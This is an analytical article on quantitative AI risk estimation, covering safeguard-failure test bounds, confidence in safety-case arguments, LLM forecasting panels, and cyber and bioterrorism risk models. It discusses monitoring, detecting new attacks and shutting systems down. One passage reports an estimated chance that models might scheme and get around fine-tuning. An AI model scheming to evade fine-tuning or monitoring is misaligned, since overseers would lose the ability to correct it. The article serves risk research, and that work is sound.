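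Analysts often leave correlations out. Andronis, Barton and Bryan (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation*, audited analyses behind 15 drug and treatment appraisals for England's health service and found that virtually all ignored correlations. Developers will rarely have enough data to measure a correlation like the one between B and C. In that case, EPA advises running the model under several assumed correlations and reporting how much the results change, as in the table. This at least shows whether the conclusion depends on assuming independence.

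### Is it worth finding out more?

A distribution also lets the developer calculate the value of better evidence. Suppose deploying the AI model brings 1 unit of benefit a year and each catastrophic event causes 40 units of harm. Deployment is then worthwhile if R is below 1/40, or 0.025 events a year.

The net value of deployment is 1 − 40 × 0.001, or 0.96 units a year, at the point estimate. At the mean it is 1 − 40 × 0.0189, or about 0.24, which is about three-quarters lower. Wilson considers it reasonable to choose the option with the highest expected net benefit. By that rule the developer should still deploy, since withholding the AI model is worth zero.

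There is also a 9% chance that R is above 0.025 and that deployment is a mistake. Value of information is the expected gain from resolving an uncertainty before deciding. If the developer could learn the true value of R first, it would deploy in the 91% of cases where R is low enough and withhold the AI model in the rest. In those remaining cases, it would avoid an average loss of about 6.1 units a year. The expected value of deciding with perfect information is therefore about 0.80, which is 0.56 more than deciding now:

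value of perfect information = E[max(0, 1 − 40R)] − max(0, E[1 − 40R]) ≈ 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56

E is the average over the distribution. The first term uses the better option for each possible value of R, and the second uses one option for all values.

No study would reveal R exactly, so 0.56 is an upper limit on what research could be worth. The developer can do the same calculation for one input. If it learned only the true chance of getting past the safeguards, it would withhold the AI model whenever that chance was above about 3.5%, and the information would be worth about 0.34 units a year. In this example the figure is the same for all three inputs, because they are equally uncertain. When they aren't, the comparison shows which one to study first, and a developer may find that it has been running more tests on an input that hardly affects the decision. (In *Toward Quantitative Modeling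 of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied Monte Carlo simulation to nine attack scenarios, no single factor explained most of the uncertainty either.)

These results are sensitive to the assumed correlation between inputs. A correlation of only about 0.05 between each pair would raise the mean to roughly 0.025 and eliminate the expected net benefit. Few people could confidently say that a correlation is 0 rather than 0.05, so the developer should treat a net value of 0.24 as too close to zero to establish a net benefit.

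The result also depends on whose costs the developer counts. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, and so entered a cost of 4 units instead of 40, the value of perfect information would fall from 0.56 to about 0.03. Further safety research would then hardly be worth paying for from the developer's point of view, even though the uncertainty about R is the same. This is one reason to have someone other than the developer set the costs.

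Information has value only if it could change the decision. For a developer that will deploy whatever it learns, the value is zero.

### What a clean test result says about the risk

The developer can test some inputs directly. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards and none succeeds. The safeguards' observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 1,000 trials it is 0.299%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, or 0.3% here. By this rule, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that safeguards fail less than once in a million attempts.

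The developer shouldn't simply enter 0.3% for B, because 0.3% is a pessimistic bound, not an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. In the example, multiplying the three original 95th percentiles gave one event a year, but if the inputs are independent, there is only a 0.2% chance that R is higher than that.

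A pessimistic input can make a result too optimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the rate gave a chance of less than 2% that the baby had the disorder, whereas their full analysis gave 5.3%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate and so understated the chance that the positive result was correct. An AI developer could likewise underestimate the chance that a misuse alert is real if it used a cautious upper bound for its monitoring system's false-alarm rate.

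Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from a distribution that reflects what the analyst already knows, updating it with the test results, and carrying the whole updated distribution forward. To update it using Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the original probability of each value of B by the chance of seeing no failures if that value were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. High values of B become much less likely because they would almost certainly have produced a failure. In the example, the mean of B falls from 2.7% to about 0.12%, and its 95th percentile from 10% to about 0.31%. The mean of R falls from 0.019 to about 0.0009 events a year, well below the threshold.

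Winkler and colleagues show that when a test finds no events, the result can still differ noticeably between starting distributions, even ones meant to express ignorance. After 1,000 trials with no events, two common ones give 95th percentiles for the event probability of 0.30% and 0.19%. A developer should therefore report its starting distribution along with the result.

### When the trials do not represent real use

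The 0.3% bound applies to real attackers only if the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and the test attempts resemble those the AI model will face in use. AI tests can easily fall short on all three conditions.

The trials are not independent if many of them are variations on one idea. If the 1,000 attempts came from 20 methods, each reworded 50 times, and a method either works or doesn't, the developer has run only 20 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of methods that work is then about 14%.

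Medical studies can also miss harms. When a study reports that a treatment caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In AI evaluations, a grader might mark a harmful answer as harmless because it is technical or in code. If graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

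Attempts in a test can also differ from real attacks. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk over time, treats risk as a property of a system in its setting, so the risk can change with deployment conditions even if the AI model stays the same. Real attackers may have months to work, share what they learn, and use methods that nobody tested. If 1% of attempts used an untested method that worked half the time, that method alone would let 0.5% of all attempts through, which is above the bound. Safeguards can also change after the test. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic found in one of its classifiers would not have shown up in trials run while the classifier was working properly.

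Ten thousand clean attempts of the same kind would lower the calculated bound to 0.03% but would provide no further evidence about the untested method.

The developer can include this doubt in the calculation. Under its original distribution for B, a run of 1,000 attempts without a single failure had only about a 5% chance of happening. The clean result could mean that the safeguards are much better than the developer thought, or that the test was too easy. Suppose that before testing, the developer saw a 10% chance that the test was so unlike real use that it would find no failures however weak the safeguards were. After the clean result, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 67%, because such a test always produces a clean result and a good test rarely would have. The mean of R is then about 0.013 events a year instead of 0.0009, which puts it back above the threshold.

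## Can confidence be calculated for a written safety argument?

Simulation needs a formula with numerical inputs, but most AI safety cases are arguments in words. An analyst can still estimate how likely each claim in the argument is to be true and combine those estimates into a probability for the conclusion. Engineers have proposed more than a dozen ways to do this, but nobody has shown that any of them gives a trustworthy figure. The calculations are more useful for finding claims that are too weak to support the conclusion.

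### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a developer argues that fewer than one in a thousand attacks will get past its safeguards, and is 99% confident in that argument. The risk stated in the claim is 0.1%, but a reader who wants to know the chance that an attack gets through also has to allow for the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two with this formula:

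overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

P is the probability that the argument is right. If the developer knows nothing about how the safeguards would perform when the argument is wrong, the cautious assumption is that they would always fail. The overall risk could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed limit. In general, if the argument has probability x of being wrong and the claimed limit is y, the risk could be as high as x + y − xy.

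Nearly all of the 1.1% comes from doubt about the argument. If the developer claimed a failure rate of one in a million with the same 99% confidence, the bound would fall only to 1.0%. A separate reason to believe that the safeguards stop at least 90% of attacks even if the main argument is wrong would help more, lowering the bound to about 0.2%.

The same arithmetic makes very low limits hard to meet. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one in ten million per year. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand when the safety argument is wrong, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% confident in the argument to stay below that limit.

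### Adding up the doubts in a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this kind of confidence for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. The analyst first checks that the conclusion follows logically from the claims supporting it, then searches for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. The analyst assigns probabilities only after dealing with these defeaters.

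The part they chose concerns new types of attack that nobody can test for in advance. The developer claims that it would detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer revises its safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case ceasing to hold.

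Each claim rests on a piece of evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is relevant, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. The argument also assumes no delays between the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave these seven components invented probabilities between 60% and 90%.

They combined the probabilities in two ways. The product rule multiplies them, which gives 17%. This is correct if the components are independent and all of them are needed. The "sum of doubts" rule subtracts each probability from 100% and adds up the results. The chance that at least one component is false can't be larger than this total, so 100% minus the total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of the conclusion. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The sum of doubts is valid however the components are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, although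 Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independence.

For the developer to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, its doubts about the seven components could total at most 5%. That is about 0.7% each, so each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. The product rule gives almost the same answer, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A full safety case is much longer, and one with 100 such components would need about 99.95% for each.

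A developer would probably struggle to justify even 99.3%. One component is a forecast that executives would shut down a system that earns the company money, and Barrett and colleagues cite pressure to keep the system online as a reason to doubt it. Anthropic's four "likely" steps raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Both rules also penalise thoroughness, because adding a claim with any doubt always lowers the result, even if the developer is only writing down a doubt that was already there. Assurance 2.0 allows analysts to compensate by raising the figure by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

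The calculation is more useful for comparing possible improvements. Under the product rule, removing the doubt that attacks might go unnoticed for weeks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing the doubt about executives would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such comparisons are the best use of the numbers, and that the absolute figure for the conclusion should not be trusted.

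### The same probabilities under different rules

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Their objection is that the rules ignore why an argument has several parts. Sometimes every part is needed, and sometimes each part is a separate reason to believe the same conclusion. They now choose the rule according to how the claims are related, and illustrate this with three claims that have probabilities of 90%, 85% and 80%:

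| How the claims support the conclusion | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the probabilities | 61% |
| Each step depends on the earlier ones | Multiply the probabilities, each given that the earlier steps hold | 76% |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the danger | Take the average | 85% |
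| They address the same doubts, so the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent reason to believe the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

(The 76% also requires two conditional probabilities, which Bloomfield and Rushby set at 89% and 95%.)

The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a 150-fold difference. Not knowing how the claims are related therefore makes the answer far more uncertain than any plausible error in the three probabilities would. This structural uncertainty gives a developer that wants a high confidence figure a reason to describe its evidence as independent.

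The new rules can still give odd results. In another example, an engineer is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, which could be dangerous if a fault caused it to run. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90% confidence of the same thing. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either method alone.

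But that is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second source of favourable evidence shouldn't make the engineer less confident. Multiplying by 90% treats all the evidence as worthless if the methods aren't independent, but the engineer would still have the test results. If confidence is 99.5% when the methods are independent and 95% when they aren't, the weighted average is about 99%.

### Modelling the seven days directly

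Bloomfield and Rushby also return to the seven-day example and conclude that multiplying the probabilities was correct there, because each step depends on the success of the one before. The product is the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines. But the developer could miss one deadline and still finish within seven days, if it detected the attack a day late and then revised the safety case in two days instead of five.

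A simulation can allow for this. This example leaves out the assumptions about relevance and delays, and keeps Barrett and colleagues' invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three deadlines. The chance of meeting all three is 43%. If the time each step takes follows an exponential distribution, a common choice for waiting times, and the three times are independent, the chance that they add up to less than seven days is 89%.

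Most of the doubt in the first figure came from how the argument divided up the seven days. The second figure has a different weakness, because the exponential distribution gives detection only a 0.2% chance of taking more than a week. If one in five new attacks went undetected for over a week, the chance of finishing in time would be below 80% however fast the other steps were.

In what Bloomfield and Rushby call internal assessment, the claim includes a probability, and the argument calculates it using a theory suited to the subject. Some nuclear safety cases do this. The rules in the table are for external assessment, in which the claim is unconditional and the analyst separately judges how likely it is to be true. The cyber case could use internal assessment if its main claim were the weaker, probabilistic kind that Barrett and colleagues describe. When a developer can model the quantity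 in a claim, doing so is usually better than multiplying the confidence levels assigned to sentences about it.

### What happened when NASA researchers tested the methods

Engineers have long disagreed about whether to quantify confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not quantified. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews by Simon Diemert and colleagues in which 13 of the 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

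The most thorough test of these methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. They reproduced each technique's own worked example where they could, then changed the example to see whether the answer remained plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible so that nobody could blame the results on misuse.

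They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three did not have a worked example that they could reproduce and adapt. Their counterexamples include:

- **A failed check that hardly mattered.** An argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them changed from good to very bad. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still accepted the argument.
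- **A score that depended on how the analyst counted hazards.** In the same argument, relabelling 19 of the hazards as a single hazard cut the score from 0.77 to 0.08, although the system and the evidence about it were the same.
- **A hazard list that nobody believed.** Confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.
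- **Incompetent engineers with good paperwork.** A questionnaire asked whether there was information on the competence of the staff who wrote the hazard log. Records showing that they were incompetent counted as a "yes", so the technique could give very high confidence in their work.

In another case, a technique treated how often a system failed separately from how severe its failures were, so it gave the same result whether the common failures were trivial or catastrophic.

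Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found very little beyond illustrative examples. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the technique's parameters. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate, but their opinions don't show that it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

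Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because analysts check the logic first. A claim with very bad evidence would fail that check, so nobody would calculate a score that hid the bad evidence. They also multiply by confidence in the hazard list instead of averaging it with other factors. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90% and confidence in the list is 0.1%, the result is about 0.09%, which is much more sensible than 86%.

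This answers the specific counterexamples fairly well, but it depends heavily on the first check. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong evidence must be before an analyst may treat a claim as true. If one developer sets the threshold at 70% and another at 99%, the same argument could receive a respectable score from the first developer but fail the second's check.

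Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about counting hazards is weaker. Averaging two claims with 95% and 50% confidence gives 72.5%, but dividing the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 91%. They call this example contrived, because a sensible analyst would have less confidence in each smaller claim. A better solution is to weight each claim by its share of the danger, which their method allows. If the ten smaller claims together keep half the weight, the result stays at 72.5%. The analyst then has to justify the weights, which requires estimating how much danger each hazard contributes.

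Avoiding known counterexamples also doesn't show that a method works. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples but no tests of this kind. The accident test would be especially hard for frontier AI, where catastrophes are too rare to compare with the scores.

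### Asking a panel of language models

Even a perfect rule for combining probabilities needs credible inputs. Barrett and colleagues tried to get these from a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to reach agreement.

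They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters (its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened), even though the humans could draw on more than six months of later news.

Well-calibrated forecasts aren't always informative, however. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the humans', so part of its advantage may have come from caution.

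The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was to prove justified. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. It put the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

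They consider this reproducibility an advantage over human experts. But 50 copies of one model have the same training data and can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is also repeatable. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the panel differed most from human forecasters on fast-changing political and organisational questions, which are common in safety cases. For now, they expect developers to use human experts, possibly with help from language models.

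### Recording doubt without a single probability

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence for and against a claim is balanced, or that there is no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. An analyst might assign 60% to "safe", 10% to "unsafe" and leave 30% undecided. The claim that the system is safe then has a belief of 60% and a plausibility of 90%, which includes the undecided 30%. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, similarly divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

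This describes poor evidence more honestly than a single figure, but it doesn't solve how to combine claims. Researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory, and several of the techniques that failed Graydon and Holloway's tests used this theory or subjective logic. Barrett and colleagues see promise in the theory's flexibility. Bloomfield and Rushby reject both approaches for Assurance 2.0. They think analysts should settle objections and check the logic before measuring confidence, and that these approaches mix the three tasks together.

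For claims that depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables linked to it. In an invented example about software testing, a faulty program had a 33% chance of passing its tests. If the developer first checked that the specification was easy to test, the chance fell to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit the inputs were "plucked from the air", but an engineer could still learn from the network that the specification's quality matters a great deal.

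A developer can also manage doubts without assigning probabilities. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to help search for defeaters, because developers are motivated to believe their systems are safe. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

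A list of resolved doubts is easier to check than a probability, but it can't include doubts that nobody has raised. It is also hard to judge whether a risk is small enough to accept when the danger is new. The seven-day plan exists because nobody can predict new types of attack. If some doubt remains about whether monitoring would detect such attacks, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks it can't describe.

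Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the cyber safety case. In the original template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues had to expand this part of the case before they could calculate anything. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from traditional safety engineering to struggle with AI, because AI systems are unpredictable and much about them is uncertain.

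Evidence from earlier in a system's development, such as how the developer chose the training data, could raise confidence more than a better formula would. If pre-release tests leave a 10% doubt and independent evidence from development also leaves 10%, together they leave only 1%. More tests of the same kind might leave the doubt close to 10%.

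## What have quantitative models of AI risk produced so far?

Since 2025, researchers have published a handful of quantitative models of AI risk, mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The top of a model's 90% range is often at least a hundred times the bottom. Only a few of the inputs come from tests of AI systems, and experts have to estimate most of the rest.

### One ransomware model from start to finish

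The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimates the yearly economic damage from each. Its best-documented risk model describes a ransomware attack in which a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small company's systems through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

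The researchers started with the damage such gangs would do without AI:

10 gangs × 200 attacks per gang × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps that all have to succeed. The researchers put getting in at 60%, running malicious code at 50%, gaining administrator privileges at 70%, moving to other machines at 65%, and the other five steps at between 80% and 90%. They were very unsure of some of these estimates. For example, their range for running code was 20% to 90%. The cost figures come from industry surveys that often disagree. In one survey, 56% of victims paid and got their data back, while two other sources put the share who pay at about 30%, the figure the researchers used. To check their estimates, they scaled them up to all ransomware gangs and got about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly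 close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024.

Next, the researchers needed to estimate how AI would change each input. They measured AI ability with two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For example, they asked how often gangs would get in with an AI model that could solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nobody has data on that. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), pointed out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats. Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are also weak. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledged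 that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for a Delphi study agreed to take part. For each of 50 combinations of input and task difficulty, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's figure with AI was only a third of the figure without it, possibly because the expert overlooked the baseline.

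This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware model. For all nine scenarios, they used simulated experts, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 given five different professional personas. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the inputs are multiplied together, so the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

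Monte Carlo simulation with the simulated experts' answers gave these results for yearly damage:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that can solve both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Solving both benchmarks roughly doubles the most likely damage, a small change compared with the width of either range. But the two rows share many uncertainties, such as the number of gangs, so the comparison between them may be more reliable than either row alone. The researchers recommend using their results for comparisons and setting priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

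Even a 200-fold range is probably too narrow. Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. This should widen the range, as correlation did in the earlier catastrophe example. But combining the ranges for gangs, attacks, success and recovery costs as independent lognormal distributions also gives a range of about 200-fold. The simulated experts therefore seem to have had few consistent disagreements, which isn't surprising for five personas of one AI model. The human experts' distribution had a much heavier upper tail.

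The range also leaves out several structural uncertainties. The risk model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, that defenders don't improve their defences in response, and that AI creates no new types of attack. To use the risk model in a safety case, a developer would have to add at least the probability that attackers get past the safeguards.

In two of the nine scenarios, the October 2025 models appear to reduce the damage. The researchers say this is because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, and because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so an overconfident expert can lower the expected damage estimate without changing any best guesses.

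### From one type of attack to a risk threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used SaferAI's method to estimate how much damage developers' capability thresholds imply, which is closer to the question a safety case addresses. For cyberattacks, it started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Most of the other inputs, including attackers' success rates and how much releasing a model openly increases risk, are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions.

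With that baseline, a 1% rise in cybercrime would cost about $5 billion a year, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. A benchmark score seems unlikely to show whether AI had caused a 1% rise or none.

Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold. For automated AI research, they proposed a limit on the rate of AI progress instead of an estimate of harm, because faster research could worsen many different risks.

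### Biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies the risk that a lone attacker or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Its model has six inputs: how many people have relevant training, what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

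Righetti then considered a hypothetical AI model that let an extra 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and also helped with planning. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%).

A laboratory trial could measure the first effect of such an AI model, but the share of people who would try is much harder to estimate. Righetti compared historical cases with a survey of experts and forecasters. Known plots with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while assassination attempts on US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates. Righetti trusted the historical cases more and settled on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. The AI scenario doubles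 this rate, assuming that more people would try if success became more likely.

The average number of deaths is also sensitive to rare, extreme epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti used imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill over 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The choice between median and mean matters here too. Righetti's headline figures, 2,000 deaths a year without the AI model and 14,000 with it, are medians of the simulated results. Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion a year, roughly the level that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm. If the distributions are approximately lognormal, the means are about 8,000 and 58,000, and the difference is worth more than $400 billion a year. A developer with a $200 billion threshold would therefore find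 the added harm below it using medians but above it using means.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the risk model and gave their own estimates. Their typical answer for the AI scenario was 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. These figures are weak evidence of agreement, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and because the range is the median of their individual ranges, which leaves out most of their disagreement. For example, if one expert's range is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%, pooling their distributions, as SaferAI does, gives roughly 0.01% to 10%. Averaging their lower bounds and their upper bounds separately on a logarithmic scale gives 0.1% to 1%, which represents neither expert's view.

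A larger 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters for the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the studies are not fully independent because Righetti recruited the superforecasters from people who had given good answers in the institute's study.

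The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial. The median respondent expected 27% of participants with AI to succeed at three core tasks, but 5% did. For participants who had only the internet, the median forecast was 12%, and 7% succeeded. Superforecasters forecast the results more accurately than the biology experts did. After learning the results, most respondents lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak only slightly.

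This is one of the few cases where anyone has checked expert estimates of AI's effects against an experiment, and the median estimate was more than five times too high. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than current ones, so a developer that relied on it could underestimate what newer models can do. The type of test also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could bring people with little training up to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer, but a developer that used only computer-based tests could overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

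Surveys that cover many risks at once are harder to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. If they always occurred together, it could be as low as 10%. The definition of catastrophic harm is also broad, since it includes losses of more than $100 billion. If losses can accumulate over many incidents, AI would meet that definition by raising the cost of cybercrime 4% above the $500 billion baseline for five years.

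### Proposals to adapt engineering methods

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the probabilities of component failures and other events to estimate how often accidents will happen. It works best when engineers can list the ways a system could fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that PRA is a poor fit for general-purpose AI because people use it in open-ended settings and it can fail in ways that are hard to notice.

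*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a systematic search for hazards. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of society it could affect, tracing how each could lead to harm. They then work backwards from possible harms to the abilities that would enable them, and record their assumptions and doubts. The method produces risk bands, so it is more useful for finding missing scenarios than for calculating an exceedance probability.

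Another proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), recommends Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also uses. The main advantage of these networks is that analysts can update the whole risk model when a new test result or incident changes one part of it. But someone still has to supply the starting probabilities, and a realistic network needs many.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like. This is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly explored when expert elicitation is appropriate for frontier AI, or what its limits are.

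### How precise are the measurements of AI itself?

Benchmark scores are among the best-measured inputs, but they are less precise than they look. The BountyBench score used in SaferAI's October 2025 results was 12.5%, or 5 of 40 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 26%. For the Cybench score of 55%, the interval is about 40% to 69%. SaferAI's results leave out this uncertainty because SaferAI treated the hardest task an AI model can solve as known.

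A benchmark with 4,000 tasks would shrink the first interval to about two percentage points, but the interval would still cover only the chance variation in which tasks the benchmark included. It would not account for the possibility that the AI model might score higher with better tools, or might have seen some of the answers in training. Most importantly, it would not measure how much the tested skills would help a real criminal.

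METR's time horizons have similar limits. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A confidence interval can reflect the limited number of tasks and attempts, but it usually leaves out uncertainty about whether human time is a good measure of difficulty and whether the curve has the right shape.

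*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tested the first assumption. The time humans needed predicted difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but only weakly for tasks that took them between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in time horizon within that range is therefore not comparable to an increase elsewhere. The strongest models are now well past that range, so the problem mainly affects forecasts that extend a trend from older models.

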